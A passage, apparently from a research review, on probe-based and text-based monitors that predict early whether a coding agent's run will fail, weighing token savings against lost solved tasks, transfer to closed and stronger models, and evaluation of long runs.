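so it pays only if g is greater than m + r. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUC in their study, and it avoided 16.0% of execution cost on SWE-bench Verified. But its own fees came to 44.9%, which is why the cost per solved task rose by about a third. Probes are cheap enough to avoid this problem. Ignoring monitoring cost, the cascade's weakest result at the 90% target, 24.7% of tokens saved, would still lower the cost per solved task by 16%.

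However, a monitor can lower the cost per solved task while greatly reducing the number of tasks solved. On SWE-bench Pro, the small monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but it stopped more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. That may suit someone who has more tasks than they can afford to run, but not someone who needs a particular task done.

### Closed models, stronger agents and longer runs

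Probes require access to the model's activations, and only the developer of a closed model has that access. Everyone else has to rely on text. The 0.6-billion-parameter monitor worked on Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash without further training, though the researchers adjusted its threshold. At the 5% setting, it saved 16.0% of tokens, compared with 12.0% for the step-count rule.

The probe studies used open models that are small by current standards, down to 1.7 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to stronger agents. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, failures were harder to predict for more capable models. Across 17 models, the within-task AUC of transcript-based predictors had a correlation of −0.66 with capability, and the AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. Perhaps weak agents fail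 in obvious ways, such as repeating a command, while strong agents make errors that look like normal work.

Evidence on transfer to new tasks is mixed. The probes for program states still worked fairly well on a second coding benchmark, but the conformal step probes got worse late in unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. Ruan and colleagues fitted new probes and thresholds for each environment and did not test whether a monitor built for one would work in another.

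Most of the runs were also short. The conformal probes covered ten steps, and the cascade made all its decisions in the first six rounds. A monitor would be most useful in runs of several hundred turns, where compaction may replace the history several times and the activations may be quite different afterwards.

A test on such runs would need several attempts at each task and a separate score for each task. It should also use checkpoints at fixed turn numbers, because a checkpoint such as "25% of the way through" depends on the final length, which is unknown during the run. One published failure monitor had an AUC of 0.630 at the 25% point, but 0.566 at a fixed turn number that showed it a similar amount of the run. The final length alone gave an AUC of 0.614.
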